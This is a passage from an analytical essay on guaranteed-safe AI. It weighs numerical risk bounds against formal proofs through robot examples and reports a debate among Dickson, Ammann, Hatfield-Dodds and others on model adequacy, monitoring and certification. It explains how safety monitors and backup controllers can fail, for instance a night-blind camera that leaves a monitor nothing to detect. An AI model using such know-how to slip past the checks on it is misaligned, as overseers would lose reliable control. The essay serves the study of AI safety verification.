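*Comparing systems.* Suppose a robot with a camera and a radar has a bound of one collision in a million deliveries, and a robot with a single all-weather sensor has a bound of five in a million. The first looks five times safer. But if snow blinds both of the first robot's sensors and causes a collision in one delivery in a thousand, the second is 200 times safer. The ranking still holds if the model behind the bounds is wrong about both robots in the same way, for example because it leaves out a danger they share equally. Even with a perfect model, a bound ranks systems by what people have managed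 to prove about them. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, different proofs about the same networks gave error bounds from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent.

*Finding the assumption that matters most.* In the kerb example, the robot has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever reaching the kerb, ten centimetres away, if it slips at most a third of the time. If it slips up to 40 percent of the time, the limit becomes

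(0.4/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 percent,

which is 18 times higher. Starting one centimetre closer only doubles the original figure. The builders should therefore spend their effort on measuring how often the wheels slip. A proof that the robot never reaches the kerb couldn't tell them this, because it fails for every slip rate above zero.

A computable bound works only for quantities that somebody put into the model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter on Dickson's post asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The problem is hopeless at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. The modeler's choice of detail therefore determines which failures can appear in the result.

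A verifier might first prove that the risk is at most one in 1,000 and then, with more computing power, lower the bound to one in 100,000. If the model leaves out running children and the real risk is one in 10,000, the first bound happens to be true of the real street, but the second is false. More computing power only brings the bound closer to the risk in the model. Data can correct the model, but only if they include cases that it gets wrong.

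A proof about a robot needs a world model, just as a bound does. Either model can be wrong, so somebody has to watch for errors during use, and bounds have no advantage over proofs here. A strict limit is easier to refute than a probability. If the model says that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, one child running faster than that refutes it. If it says that the camera misses somebody in at most one delivery in 1,000, and the real rate is two in 1,000, it typically takes about 8,000 deliveries before the evidence favours the higher rate by 20 to one. Somebody also has to find out about each miss. If the camera can't detect people at night, it reports an empty street, and a monitor that relies on the camera has nothing unusual to detect.

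Hatfield-Dodds replied under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but it still makes sense to use monitoring alongside a numerical bound, since airliners have to meet numerical safety targets and also carry warning systems.

Ammann describes a design that depends less on long predictions. An advanced controller may drive the robot as long as the robot stays where a simpler backup can still bring it to safety. The verifier then has to check only about two steps ahead. But the verifier still needs an accurate model of what the backup can do. If the model leaves out ice, the robot may already be too close to the kerb when the backup takes over.

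In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Omohundro proposes a stricter rule, under which an AI that can't supply a proof that its plan meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Nobody could prove, in a realistic model, that a robot will never hit anyone, so requiring that proof would rule out every robot. A numerical limit on the risk lets regulators refuse deployment of some robots and allow others.

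Because the model may be wrong, a bound is better evidence for refusing a system than for allowing it, although developers will mostly want it for permission. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a verifier shows that the risk is at least one in 1,000 even in a model that leaves out children and snow. Adding them would probably raise the risk, so the refusal stands. But if the verifier shows that the risk is below the limit, a single missing hazard can make the permission a mistake. Regulators who refuse a system because of a high upper bound may still be refusing a safe one, since the bound may come from a weak proof or a very cautious model.

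### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute runs together three questions: whether a bound is valid in its model, whether the model is adequate, and whether anyone can tell.

There is little disagreement that the proofs are valid. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts the theorems of Bengio and colleagues, and Dickson doesn't object to proofs about symbols. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can obtain useful bounds, partly because neural networks have far too many parameters to verify. Ammann largely agrees about the networks but replies that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't need to verify them. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. The large verification projects of 2026 fit that expectation so far.

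Whether these guarantees are adequate depends on the task, and Dickson and Ammann agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment. Ammann recommends her approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't think it is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. They disagree about the cases in between, such as DNA synthesis, and about how much the well-understood ones matter. Dickson thinks nearly all the worst threats involve people and other complex surroundings, while Ammann thinks securing software and infrastructure would remove many of the ways an AI could do large-scale harm.

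Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, and about the most advanced AI when arguing that they are necessary. This is a serious criticism of the 2024 paper. The paper argues that highly capable, general systems need guarantees, but its most feasible example is translating computer code.

Supporters and critics disagree most about whether anyone can tell that a model is adequate. Supporters say that outsiders can audit a written model and a monitor can compare it with events. Critics reply that nobody can inspect what the model leaves out. Supporters are right about false assumptions. Almost any parent who read "nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second" would object at once. Critics are right that omissions are harder to spot, though a written list can help even then. If the designers of the early-warning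 station at Thule had listed everything their radar might detect, an astronomer could have asked about the moon. But a flaw in the safety argument for the RHIC accelerator went unnoticed for five years, even though experts had examined the argument.

Dickson raises a further problem that would remain even if the model were perfect. Anyone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the proof describes the machine they are using, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Users of a chatbot on a distant server can't check this directly. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need to trust the hardware.

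Experiments are needed to measure how often audits and monitors catch a wrong model. Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another participant called this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the larger physical demonstrations.
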